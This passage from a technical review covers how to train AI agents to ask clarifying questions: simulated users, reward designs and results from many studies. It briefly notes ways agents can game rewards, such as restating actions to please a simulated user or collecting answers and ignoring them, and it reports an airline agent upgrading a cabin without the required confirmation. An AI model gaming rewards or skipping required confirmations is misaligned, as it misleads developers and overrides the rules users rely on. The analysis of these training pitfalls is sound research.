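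Current agents barely distinguish relevant facts from their twins. Before submitting a first plan, GPT-6.1 Sol learned 52% of the relevant facts and 41% of the twins. On 17 larger tasks, it asked about 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. Its average loss was 0.03 when it had every fact at the start and 0.60 when it had to ask, so planning itself was not the main difficulty.

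The user could reject a plan, and the agent could then revise it twice. GLM-5.3 Flash asked fewer than one question per task, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after revisions. If the reward were based on the final plan, an agent could therefore earn it by trial and error as well as by asking.

### A lookup table or a language model

The simplest simulated user is a table of questions and answers. *Interactive Classification by Asking Informative Questions* (2019) describes an early version that sampled its replies from recorded human answers in proportion to how often people had given them. The system chose its questions from a known set, so finding the right row was easy.

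Modern agents write their own questions, so a table of stored questions can fail to match a good one. If the stored question is "Which field identifies duplicates?", a simple text match may not recognise "How do I know that two rows are the same person?" as equivalent. Developers can use a language model to match the question while still restricting the reply. The simulated user in *AskToAct* (2025) chooses from a short list of permitted responses. It refuses to answer several questions at once and volunteers nothing. In *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), a database benchmark, the simulated user classifies the question before writing a reply. Ordinary simulated users often leaked the correct solution when the agent asked something they should have refused to answer. The two-step version handled 87.3 to 97.3% of such questions correctly.

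Alternatively, a language model can play the user. Pu and colleagues give GPT-4.1 the complete instruction, the shortened one and a list of what is missing. The model may reveal only what the complete instruction contains. By default, it answers other questions by telling the agent to use its best judgement, but on MCP-Atlas it says that it isn't sure or can't remember. The default reply permits a guess, whereas the MCP-Atlas reply only means that this user can't help.

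The task also determines what the simulated user may reveal. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), the simulated user for mathematics has the correct answer but may use it only to judge the agent's attempt and point out a wrong step. The simulated user for coding has the full specification and answers the question asked, without pasting the specification or writing code. In *ToolTurns* (2026), the user can't attribute a name, number or date to the agent unless it appeared in the conversation.

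A lookup table mostly errs by failing to recognise good questions. A language model understands more questions but is more likely to reveal or invent things. Either kind of error can change what the agent learns:

| Error by the simulated user | Effect on the agent's score | What training then favours |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't recognise a good question | The question gains nothing | Guessing |
| Gives a wrong answer | An agent that follows it fails | Guessing, or ignoring answers |
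| Volunteers the missing fact | The agent passes without asking | Waiting to hear the fact |
| Invents a requirement | An agent that meets it may fail the check | Ignoring the user |

In the customer example, if asking carries a penalty of 0.1 and more than 30% of the simulated user's answers are wrong, guessing email scores higher on average than asking. This is true even if real users would always answer correctly.

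Small language models can make many mistakes when they play the simulated user. Li and colleagues, in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, checked eight ambiguous financial questions by hand. A 7-billion-parameter simulated user gave replies consistent with the hidden intent for all eight, while a 3-billion-parameter user did so for only one. Training with the smaller user produced an agent that asked about fewer ambiguous questions and gave worse answers after asking. The 7-billion-parameter user worked about as well as GPT-4o, so a developer doesn't necessarily need the largest model.

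When a simulated user volunteers facts, the problem is harder to notice because the agent's score stays high. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the model that played the user. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated user broke at least one of its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. One simulated user opened a phone-support conversation with a name and number that the agent was supposed to request.

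Premature disclosure changed the agent's success rate by only about four points on average. But in successful conversations where it occurred, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions. A completion reward would give these conversations full reward, even though the agent had practised less of what the task was meant to teach. Jain and Sandhu didn't train an agent on them, so we don't know how much this affects learning. They also relied on Claude Opus 4.8 both to write the grading criteria and to apply them.

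Gemma-31B followed all its instructions as a simulated user in 84.5% of conversations, at under two cents per conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive model tested, did so in 77.8%, at about 18 cents.

### How people answer differently

A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person. Tang and colleagues recruited 19 people to play the user in 79 sessions across 22 of their planning tasks. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated user, given only the facts and the rules for answering, omitted that fact in 7% of its replies.

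A simulated user that always explains the problem gives the agent an easy way to recover without asking. People were harder to work with at some stages, but the agent's first plan was impossible to carry out less often with them (32.9% of sessions) than with the ordinary simulated user (48.5%). The participants also had help that many real users wouldn't have, including a written list of the hidden facts and an automatic check of each plan. Without that check, some might not have noticed that a plan was wrong.

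Tang and colleagues then built CalOp, a simulated user that imitates these habits. A program first chooses a type of response, such as rejecting a plan with or without an explanation, at the rates observed in participants. One language-model call then selects the facts to reveal, and another writes the reply. CalOp left out the correcting fact 48% of the time, and only 1.1% of its answers in a separate test were wrong or invented. Averaged across 11 measures, its behaviour was about twice as close to people's as the ordinary simulated user's was. That comparison includes the nine participants whose behaviour set CalOp's rates, so it may overstate how well CalOp would imitate new people. The agent's final plans were about equally good with people, CalOp and the ordinary simulated user.

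A much larger comparison found that simulated users tend to make the agent look more successful. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users work with the same agent on 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. People were less polite and wrote more short messages, which made up 29% of their turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the user. Simulated users also tended to supply more details at the start.

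Telling a model to behave more like a person didn't solve this. On 50 tasks, a prompt based on these findings made GPT-5-mini more realistic in some ways but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Models trained to imitate users also still differed from real users.

How closely simulated users match real ones also varies between groups of people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 shopping tasks. Among Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success rates with simulated and real users differed by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. An agent trained only with simulated users could therefore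 improve less for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom it already succeeds less often.

Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulated users make the hardest tasks look harder than they are. Part of this effect is probably due to how they chose the tasks. They classed a task as hardest if the agent failed it five times in a row with a simulated user. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time.

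Other checks were more favourable. For *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in phone-style apps, reviewers read 312 simulated replies and judged only four incorrect. But they judged whether a person would plausibly give each reply, and didn't compare the replies with what people actually said. *TellOnce* (2026) made that comparison using corrections that five AI researchers had given to coding agents. The simulated user scored 0.906 out of 1 at predicting when a researcher would object, but identified the preference behind the objection only 66.8% of the time. Identifying the preference matters more for training an agent to ask, because the answer to a question has to contain what the person wants.

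Some simulated users also decide when the conversation ends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked 89 conversations and found that people and the simulated user agreed in 72 of them on whether the agent's last answer was satisfactory. The simulated user accepted seven of the 15 answers that people rejected. If acceptance earns the reward, the agent is rewarded for these answers too.

### Training with users who say too little

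Bao and colleagues tested whether training with less informative simulated users helps agents deal with people who leave things out. They used shopping tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and ToolWOZ, a set of travel and restaurant bookings. They left the simulated user unchanged but replaced some sentences of each reply with "[inaudible]" before the agent saw it. Each sentence had a 0, 20 or 40% chance of being replaced. The simulated user wasn't told that anything was missing, but still had the information and could repeat it.

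This design changes only what reaches the agent. Prompting the user to be vaguer might also have changed what it wanted or knew. The table shows the success rates of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model after GRPO training:

| User in training | Shopping, full replies | Shopping, 40% hidden | Booking, full replies | Booking, 40% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
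| Full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% hidden | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% hidden | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training the agent on replies with hidden sentences didn't reliably prepare it for such replies. On the shopping tasks, the agent trained with full replies did best even when 40% of the sentences were missing. On the bookings, training with 20% hidden did 2.5 points better, but three runs of one configuration differed by more than that, by up to 6.1 points. Mixing the three levels of hiding during training, or gradually hiding more, gave no clear improvement.

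A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the agent ask five times as often after a hidden sentence, but success barely changed, rising 1.9 points for the untrained model and falling 1.2 points for the one trained with full replies. In a separate test, Bao and colleagues went back to moments where a needed detail seemed to have disappeared. Restoring the full reply raised success by 11 points. A single request at that moment to repeat the reply recovered 41% of this gain, or 25% in the cases that survived a closer check. Asking after every hidden sentence recovered only 12%, so the agent needed to recognise which missing detail still mattered.

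Bao and colleagues did better with a method in which the agent writes down what the task needs and what is missing. Training then compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation, so a useful turn can get more credit than the rest of the conversation. When 40% of the sentences in the simulated user's replies were hidden in both training and testing, a 2-billion-parameter model succeeded on 76.8% of bookings, compared with 72.0% using GRPO. But when the model was trained with their method and full replies, it reached 72.9%. For the larger model, training with the two kinds of replies led to success rates of 81.5% and 80.8%. The training method seems to have mattered at least as much as the incomplete replies.

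These results don't rule out a benefit from more realistic simulated users. The models were small, and the marker "[inaudible]" showed the agent exactly where something was missing, which doesn't happen when a person forgets to mention a budget. For now, though, there is little reason to expect that making training answers less informative will, by itself, make the agent ask better questions. It is safer to start by training with accurate answers and testing with a range of less helpful users.

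### Checks before training

Before any training, a developer can run simple scripted agents against the simulated user, including one that asks directly about every hidden fact and then does the task with the answers. Tang and colleagues' scripted agent found the best plan with CalOp on 21 of 22 tasks. It failed on the other because the user mentioned a football match but not that the person would be unavailable, so training could not have taught an agent to solve that task reliably by asking.

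A second script should do the work without asking anything. If it often passes tasks where the missing fact determines the outcome, that fact is leaking from the user's messages or the agent's files. A third script should ask about facts the simulated user doesn't have, to see whether it invents them, and ask broad questions such as "Anything else?", to see whether it reveals everything. If 300 such questions produce no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. If only 20 are asked and none produces an error, the rate could still be as high as about 14%.

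The scripts should also vary in conversational style. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the same simulated user completed 62.8% of its workflows correctly with an assistant that reported only success or failure, and 92.8% with one that restated what it had just tried. The restatements helped the simulated user keep track of its own progress. During training, an agent could therefore earn a higher score by learning to restate its actions, without getting better at the task.

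Because the agent's questions change as it learns, the developer should repeat these checks during training. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes an audit of 667 answers to each of two trained agents. The simulated user was supposed to reveal one detail at a time, but it revealed two or more in 31% of its answers to the agent trained with patient users and 20% of its answers to the one trained with impatient users. Only 1 to 3% of the details it revealed were unprompted, so the agents got most of the information by asking.

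The developer should then test the agent with a different simulated user from the one in training, and with people on a smaller set of tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend choosing easy and hard tasks from each subject area and checking whether agents rank in the same order with people as with simulated users. The test should not include people whose conversations the developer used to tune the simulated user.

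## Rewarding the result of the whole conversation

Once a simulated user gives reliable answers, a developer can let the agent finish the conversation, score the final result and use that score to reward the earlier questions. A question earns reward if the conversations that contain it end better than those that don't, so nobody has to decide in advance which questions are good.

Scoring each reply by itself puts questions at a disadvantage. When an agent asks which field identifies a duplicate customer, the database doesn't change, so the reply scores 0 even if the question leads to the right deletion one turn later.

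The simplest remedy is to score the task at the end of a conversation with a simulated user, as Sun and colleagues did to train their task-only agent. Other researchers have tried to connect the final result more closely to the questions that led to it.

### Judging a reply by the turns that follow

Preference ratings of single replies tend to favour finished answers over questions. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) instead have simulated users answer the model's question first, then base the comparison on the model's next response.

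The researchers used short factual questions that people had typed into Google, many of which had several acceptable answers. For a query with three acceptable answers, the method simulates three users, each wanting a different one. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them, while a good clarifying question can lead to the right answer for all three. The method ranks the reply that satisfies more users higher. In a tie, it ranks the direct answer higher, so a clarifying question that makes no difference is ranked lower.

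The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred reply in each pair more likely and the other less likely. When Llama 3 answered directly, it scored 24.8 out of 100 for agreement with the answers users wanted. A version trained to ask by copying examples scored 31.5. That version scored 30.9 after further training with ordinary ratings of single replies, and 36.5 after further training with ratings that judged questions by the later answers.

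These last three versions asked about every query, so the comparison shows that the questions improved but doesn't test decisions about when to ask. The score also rose from 31.2 to 42.9 on queries with only one right answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help even when a query isn't ambiguous. But the simulated user had the expected answer in its prompt, and the researchers removed only replies that contained it outright, so hints in the remaining replies may explain part of the gain.

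A version that could choose whether to ask did so for 57% of queries and scored 29.1. The Llama 2 equivalent's choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, hardly better than the 52.1% expected if it had asked equally often but at random. It was somewhat better at recognising clear queries that it could answer correctly.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify*, simulated longer conversations. Their method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), starts from recorded conversations with a label for whether the assistant should ask or answer at each turn. Each turn has a winning reply, which takes the right action, and a losing reply, which takes the wrong one. During training, the model writes its own reply. If it takes the wrong action, its reply becomes the new losing example. Otherwise, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives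 an answer. The whole exchange becomes the winning example if that answer is right and the losing example if it is wrong. A well-timed question can therefore still end up in a losing example if the model can't use the user's response to answer correctly.

The table shows scores out of 100 for a 7-billion-parameter model that learned from 50 conversations about financial tables.

| Training | Choosing whether to ask | Final answers | Answers after a question |
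|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the recorded replies | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| ACT without simulated continuations | 81.4 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |

Simulating the rest of the conversation barely affected when the model asked, which it could learn from the labels. The simulation mainly helped the model use what the user said. The advantage over copying was smaller with more data. With 250 conversations, answers after a clarifying question scored 62.0 with ACT and 56.7 with copying.

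### Simulating several possible futures

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, did without labels for when to ask. For each reply the model might give, their method simulates several ways the conversation could continue, scores each one, and uses the average as the reply's reward:

conversation score = task score − length penalty + interactivity score

The task score compares the final document, program or solution with a reference. The length penalty discourages conversations that make the user read and write a lot. Another language model rates how interactive the conversation was.

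In one example, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. The other asks about the user's requirements. A judge of helpfulness preferred the code. When each reply was scored on the task by itself, both got zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the reward included the next two or three turns, the question scored much higher.

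Looking further ahead generally improved the results but took more computing. Suppose a developer compares eight possible replies at each of five turns and simulates three two-turn continuations for each reply. That requires 240 simulated exchanges to train on one five-turn conversation. Wu and colleagues chose to look two turns ahead as a compromise.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. The best all-round trained version solved 16.5% of difficult mathematics problems, against 12.5% for the prompted model, and passed 13.0% of coding tests, against 11.0%. It also wrote less text per conversation. Interactivity rose far more than task performance, but the training rewarded interactivity directly, so the increase is weak evidence that the questions were useful.

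The better evidence comes from 201 people who each wrote a document with one of three assistants. People using the trained model reported 17.6% higher satisfaction than those using the original, and finished 10.4% sooner. They also finished 15.6% sooner than those using the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. Some complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given. Everyone had to complete at least eight turns, so the study didn't test whether people would have put up with the questions if they had been free to stop sooner.

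The coding version also asked more selectively on a reading test it hadn't trained on. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions and 27.7% of clear ones, compared with 16.3% and 9.6% for the original model. Training widened the gap from 7 points to 25, but also nearly tripled the rate of needless questions.

### Working out which question helped

A score for the whole conversation doesn't show which question helped, so when an attempt succeeds, standard GRPO reinforces its useful and pointless questions alike. Over many conversations, useful questions should be reinforced more than pointless ones, but this can take a lot of data.

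Suppose asking a question raises the chance of success from 60% to 70%, and the model asks it in four of eight attempts. The difference between the two measured success rates has a standard error of about 34 percentage points, more than three times the 10-point effect. With 32 attempts, half of them including the question, the standard error is still about 17 points, so the model can learn the effect only by combining many tasks.

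*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by training a second model, called a critic, to judge each turn. In its programming tasks, the agent receives a short description of a function and has up to ten rounds to consult a simulated user that can see a reference solution. At the end, the agent scores 1 or 0 based on ten hidden tests.

The critic also has access to the reference solution, but the agent doesn't. From pairs of recorded conversations about the same task, the critic learns to give the turns of the more successful conversation a higher total value. The researchers then generate 16 possible replies at each turn, have the critic rank them, and train the agent to prefer replies from the top half to those from the bottom half.

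Llama-3.1-8B solved 22.4% of the tasks before training. DPO on whole conversations raised this to 34.4%, and training with the critic raised it to 40.4%, equal to GPT-4o. The critic needed plenty of data, though, and whole-conversation DPO did better with 3,000 training examples. The critic also needed access to the reference solution. Without it, the agent reached only 31.2%, less than with whole-conversation DPO, so dividing credit between turns is worthwhile only if the critic divides it accurately.

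*UserRL* (2025) supports this caution. In its eight environments with simulated users, changing how the whole conversation was scored worked better than making fine distinctions between turns. The models needed example conversations before reinforcement learning could improve them much. They did well with other simulated users and with real people in some evaluations, but the human study had only five participants, according to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*.

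### Looking ahead from each question

A question can be valuable because it makes the next question possible. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) developed DialogGRPO, a method that credits such questions. They took 4,930 detailed requests to a commercial AI assistant and removed the purpose, or the purpose and most of the details. A simulated user reveals each missing fact only if the agent asks about it.

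Before training, another language model, GLM-5.1, proposes several questions at each point in the conversation. The simulated user answers them, and the program records which facts the agent would then have. If two series of questions uncover the same facts, the program merges them, so it doesn't have to explore the same situation twice. The result is a map of possible conversations. The score for a complete route through it is:

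conversation reward = answer coverage − charge per question × number of questions

Answer coverage is high when the final answer reflects everything the user wanted and adds nothing they didn't. It is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two shares: how much of the answer matches the user's wishes, and how many of those wishes the answer reflects. Each question then receives its own reward:

turn reward = lookahead value + immediate gain

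The immediate gain increases with the number of new facts, up to a limit. The lookahead value is the average conversation reward over several continuations of the conversation after that question.

Suppose a user writes "sort out the customer list" and has six unstated wishes. They want to remove duplicates, match records by account number, keep the newest copy and archive the others. They also want only European customers and a CSV file. The agent can ask two questions.

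The agent could begin with "What should I do with the list?" The answer reveals only that the user wants to remove duplicates, but the agent can then use its second question to ask how to recognise a duplicate, which copy to keep and what to do with the others. It ends with four facts. If it instead begins with "Which customers, and what file format?", it learns two facts at once, but must use its second question to find out what the task is, and ends with three.

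In this example, each question carries a penalty of 0.1, and each new fact brings an immediate gain of 0.05. The lookahead value subtracts the penalty for the one remaining question. The final answer contains nothing the user didn't want.

| First question | New facts | Final facts | Coverage | Lookahead value | Immediate gain | Turn reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What should I do with the list? | 1 | 4 of 6 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
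| Which customers, and what file format? | 2 | 3 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Immediate gain alone would favour asking about customers and file format. With the lookahead value included, asking about the task wins.

This result assumes that the agent always asks the useful follow-up. If it asks about customers and file format instead, it ends with only three facts. Asking about the task first has the higher reward only if more than three in eight simulated routes continue with the useful follow-up. A developer who samples one or two routes could easily rank the questions in the wrong order.

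The table compares versions of Qwen3.5-27B on 250 complete requests and two incomplete versions of each. The imitation version copied the highest-scoring conversations from the map.

| Version | Ask rate: complete | Ask rate: purpose missing | Ask rate: most facts missing | Coverage: complete | Coverage: purpose missing | Coverage: most facts missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
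| Prompted to ask | 42.8% | 38.4% | 47.2% | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Imitation | 6.4% | 82.0% | 85.6% | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| DialogGRPO | 5.2% | 88.4% | 91.2% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

DialogGRPO made the model far more selective than prompting did, but imitation achieved most of the improvement. Zhang, Bao and colleagues attribute the low ask rate on complete requests to the comparison between questions, which they say discourages asking when every question is poor. This is doubtful because subtracting a group's average score shows which question is best but removes the information about whether any was worth asking. The imitation version, which didn't use these comparisons, was also almost as restrained.

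Coverage also rose by 0.16 on complete requests, where the model rarely asked questions, so some of the improvement on incomplete requests probably comes from writing better answers. The gain was largest, at 0.29, when most of the facts were missing, which suggests that the questions helped too.

Removing the lookahead value left only the reward for what a question reveals at once. Coverage on the two kinds of incomplete request fell to 0.58 and 0.60, slightly below the results of imitating good conversations. Removing the immediate gain instead lowered coverage to 0.60 and 0.66.

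The habit of asking carried over only partly to other material. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, the ask rate rose from 1.1% to 16.3%. The researchers also tested the CollabLLM model on their own incomplete requests, and it asked for clarification on 3.2% and 4.4% of them. The same base model trained with DialogGRPO did so on 76.6% and 82.0%, but unlike CollabLLM, it had been trained on requests of this type. An agent that learns to ask in one kind of task may need further training for another.

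### Questions before a long task

Looking ahead is harder when finishing the task takes a long time. A research agent may spend half an hour reading websites before it produces a report, so a developer can't easily generate a report for every possible question. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model to question the user before the research began. They rewarded its questions for resembling the missing parts of the request, and used finished reports only to test the trained model.

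The researchers expanded 50 research tasks into 2,347 turns of dialogue written by a language model, and trained the questioner on these. They then let it talk to a live simulated user, which exposed problems absent from the written dialogues, such as repeating questions and ignoring answers. For the second round, they retrained the original model on both sets of conversations, with penalties for repeated and irrelevant questions.

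On 50 new tasks, reports from Qwen's research agent scored 39.4 out of 100 without questions, 42.9 with a questioner trained only on the written dialogues, and 43.7 after both stages. Most of the improvement therefore came from the written dialogues. Training with the live user had a larger effect on the questions, raising the share that matched something the user wanted from 23% to 36%.

The researchers had taken some of the users' unstated wishes from the rubrics that graded the reports, so the questions were well suited to raising those scores. On a benchmark covering mostly different fields, report quality rose less, from 53.4 to 55.2.

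The questioner always asked questions for a fixed number of turns, so it didn't learn to tell whether a request needed any. Increasing the number of turns from three to nine raised the share of the user's wishes it uncovered from 14% to 27%. With twelve turns it uncovered only slightly more, and the reports got worse.

### Learning to use a few questions well

If a user will answer only a few questions, the agent needs to choose the most useful ones. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, published in October 2026, studied this with detailed descriptions of photographs. The researchers removed one to 15 details from each description. The agent, Qwen3-8B, asked questions and then wrote a full description, and its reward was the share of the removed details that appeared in it.

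The method needs no critic and no separate reward for each question. It runs 32 conversations for every incomplete description and subtracts their average reward from the reward of each one. If the agent can guess a detail from the request, most of the 32 conversations will include it, so guessing it earns little credit. Unlike standard GRPO, the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which avoids magnifying tiny differences in reward.

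With one question allowed per missing detail, the trained agent recovered 78.2% of the details, compared with 27.7% before training. When neither version could ask questions, they recovered 13.6% and 14.8%. The training therefore improved the agent's questions and its use of the answers, not its guessing.

The agent was less good at deciding when to stop asking. It had trained with a fixed number of questions, and when the researchers let it choose, it usually asked too few and recovered fewer details. Training with simulated users who might lose patience didn't help either. With such users, the agent trained this way recovered 65.9% of the details, while the agent trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

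In a preregistered study, 76 people described photographs to the original and trained agents, answering up to 15 questions and stopping whenever they liked. With the trained agent, they answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9, finished about a minute and a half sooner, and got descriptions and images closer to the photograph. But the questions were longer, and the average conversation grew from 195 to 267 words, so counting questions alone would overstate the effort they saved. Participants could look at the photograph throughout, whereas many real users have a less clear idea of what they want.

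### When the simulated user shapes the result

Preparing conversations in advance, as in *SWEET-RL* and DialogGRPO, avoids running a simulated user at every training step. But the agent's questions change as it learns, and the prepared conversations may not include the new questions. A live simulated user can respond to them, though the agent may then learn habits that work only with that user.

A rising reward during training doesn't rule this out. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same chat assistant with different simulated users and tested it with 283 people. Training with a language model playing the user raised the assistant's reward, but people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 51% of the time. The figure was 58% when the simulated user had learned from real people's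 messages.

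## Rewarding each question

A developer who scores only the end of a conversation can't easily tell which question helped. The developer can instead score each question as soon as the user answers it. The model then gets feedback sooner, and the developer doesn't have to run the whole task every time, which matters when a task takes hours. But the score for a question is only a proxy for a better result, so an agent can learn to raise the score without getting better at the task.

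### Matching questions to known gaps

A developer who removed facts from an instruction knows what the agent should ask about. Trinh and colleagues used this knowledge to train an agent on tasks from HiL-Bench, their set of incomplete programming and database tasks. Each task has three to five gaps. Human annotators recorded every gap, its answer and several ways of asking about it. When the agent asks a question with the ask tool, a language model compares the question with these records. The agent gets the answer if its question targets a gap, and the reply "irrelevant question" if it doesn't.

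Each question that uncovers a gap earns 0.3, and each irrelevant or repeated question loses 0.1. At the end of the episode, the agent also earns the share of gaps it found:

reward = 0.3 × gaps found − 0.1 × wasted questions + gaps found ÷ total gaps

Suppose the request to delete duplicate customers has four gaps: how to recognise a duplicate, which copy to keep, what to do with the other copies, and where to save the log. The last column of the table shows Ask-F1, the score HiL-Bench uses for testing. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's questions that were relevant and the share of gaps it found.

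| Gaps found | Wasted questions | Training reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.60 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.20 | 1.00 |

Trinh and colleagues say that the training reward preserves the aim of Ask-F1, but the two scores rank the middle rows in opposite orders. The training reward is slightly higher for an agent that asks ten questions and finds the fourth gap than for one that asks four questions and misses it.

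The reward is lenient because finding a gap in this task earns 0.55 in total, while a wasted question loses only 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap. The researchers made the bonus larger than the penalty so that the model would try asking questions. Once it asks readily, a developer could raise the penalty. A penalty of 0.55 would raise the threshold to 50%.

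The researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3 on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others, separately for database and software tasks. In both cases, the trained model found more of the gaps, a larger share of its questions were relevant, and it completed more tasks. Training on one kind of task also improved its questions on the other, though by less than training on the same kind.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to notice uncertainty it can't resolve alone. The transfer is encouraging, but the model may have learned mainly to use the ask tool more and to ask about one detail at a time. This explanation is simpler, since both kinds of task used the same tool, the same program for matching questions and a similar number of gaps. Every task also had gaps, so the results don't show whether the model would refrain from asking when nothing was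 missing. With only 30 test tasks, one extra success raises the pass rate by 3.3 percentage points.

The matching program affects what the agent learns, too. In a check against human labels, it recognised 91% of relevant questions, so it would penalise about one good question in eleven. It also credits each question with at most one gap, so an agent that asks about three gaps in one message gets only one answer, although many people would prefer one message to three interruptions.

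The reward doesn't include finishing the task. This does little harm in HiL-Bench, where an agent can't pass without filling every gap, but on other tasks an agent could collect answers and then ignore them.

### Drawing out what the user hasn't said

Listing every gap in an open-ended writing task is hard. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a looser match. They took writing tasks from professionals in 25 fields and hid the procedure an expert would follow and the requirements for the finished document. For each question, a simulated user lists the hidden sentences it would need to answer it. The question earns 1 if the list contains at least one sentence and 0 if it is empty.

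A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to ask up to five questions this way, and GPT-4o then wrote the document. The documents satisfied 65% of the items on a checklist, compared with 50% when the questioner was untrained. Training the questioner to imitate invented conversations instead resulted in only 46%. Three people also compared 30 pairs of outputs from the trained questioner and o3-mini. They preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20%.

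The checklist came from the hidden requirements, so the questioner was partly learning to ask for the items it would be marked on. The reward also takes no account of repetition or of how much work a question is to answer. When the task was to plan maths teaching for six-year-olds, one of the trained model's questions began "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework". A teacher who answers that has done much of the planning. The human comparison wouldn't have exposed this problem, because people were told to favour questions that would inspire a brainstorming session.

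### Measuring information gain

A developer can do without a list of gaps by measuring how much an answer reveals about what the user wants. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng and colleagues write out the user's true goal and have a language model calculate how probable that text is, given the conversation so far. They repeat the calculation with the question and answer added:

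reward = average log-probability of the goal after the answer − average log-probability before the question

The average is over the tokens of the goal, so longer goals don't get larger rewards. If the agent asks nothing, the reward is zero.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange size 6 trainers for grey leather ones in size 10 and charge the difference to a gift card. The agent already knows about the new pair but not the gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange lowers the average log-probability of the goal's tokens from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of about −0.05. Asking how they want to pay raises it to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65. This means the typical probability of each token nearly doubles, from 3.8% to 7.3%. The question may not account for the whole increase, because the customer's reply also mentioned the old pair's size and colour.

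This reward includes no real penalty for asking a question. Suppose the goal is just the name of the rule for matching duplicate customers. An ideal reasoner who is 60% sure of the rule gains 0.67 on average by learning it. At 95% the average gain is 0.20, which is still positive, even though guessing is better at that point if each question carries a penalty of 0.1. The small negative reward in the trainer example arose because extra text made the goal slightly harder for the model to predict. That effect is an unreliable way to protect a user's time, and a developer would do better to subtract an explicit penalty.

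The reward also discourages confirmation requests, even when company rules require them, because they reveal little information. In one of the paper's examples, an airline agent upgraded a passenger's cabin without the required confirmation. A developer who uses this reward therefore has to check separately that the agent gets required confirmations.

Deng and colleagues trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model to decide, after each tool call by the main agent, whether to ask the user a question. They trained it on shop conversations from τ-bench and tested it on 115 other shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table shows success rates with Qwen3-8B as the main agent.

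| Questioner | Shop | Airline | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained with a judge of question quality | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained with information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 1.3 |

The differences in success are small. On the airline tasks, the agent completed one or two more tasks out of 50 with a questioner than without one. There was also little to gain, since the agent succeeded only 18% of the time even when the user explained everything at the start.

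Another result suggests that these figures could easily shift by a few points. When the researchers rewarded the log-probability after the answer without subtracting the value before the question, average success fell to 12.8%. But the training compares questions asked at the same point in a conversation, so the value before the question is the same for all of them, and subtracting the group's average removes it anyway. The two versions should have nearly the same effect unless silence was scored differently, so the five-point gap probably reflects chance or an implementation detail.

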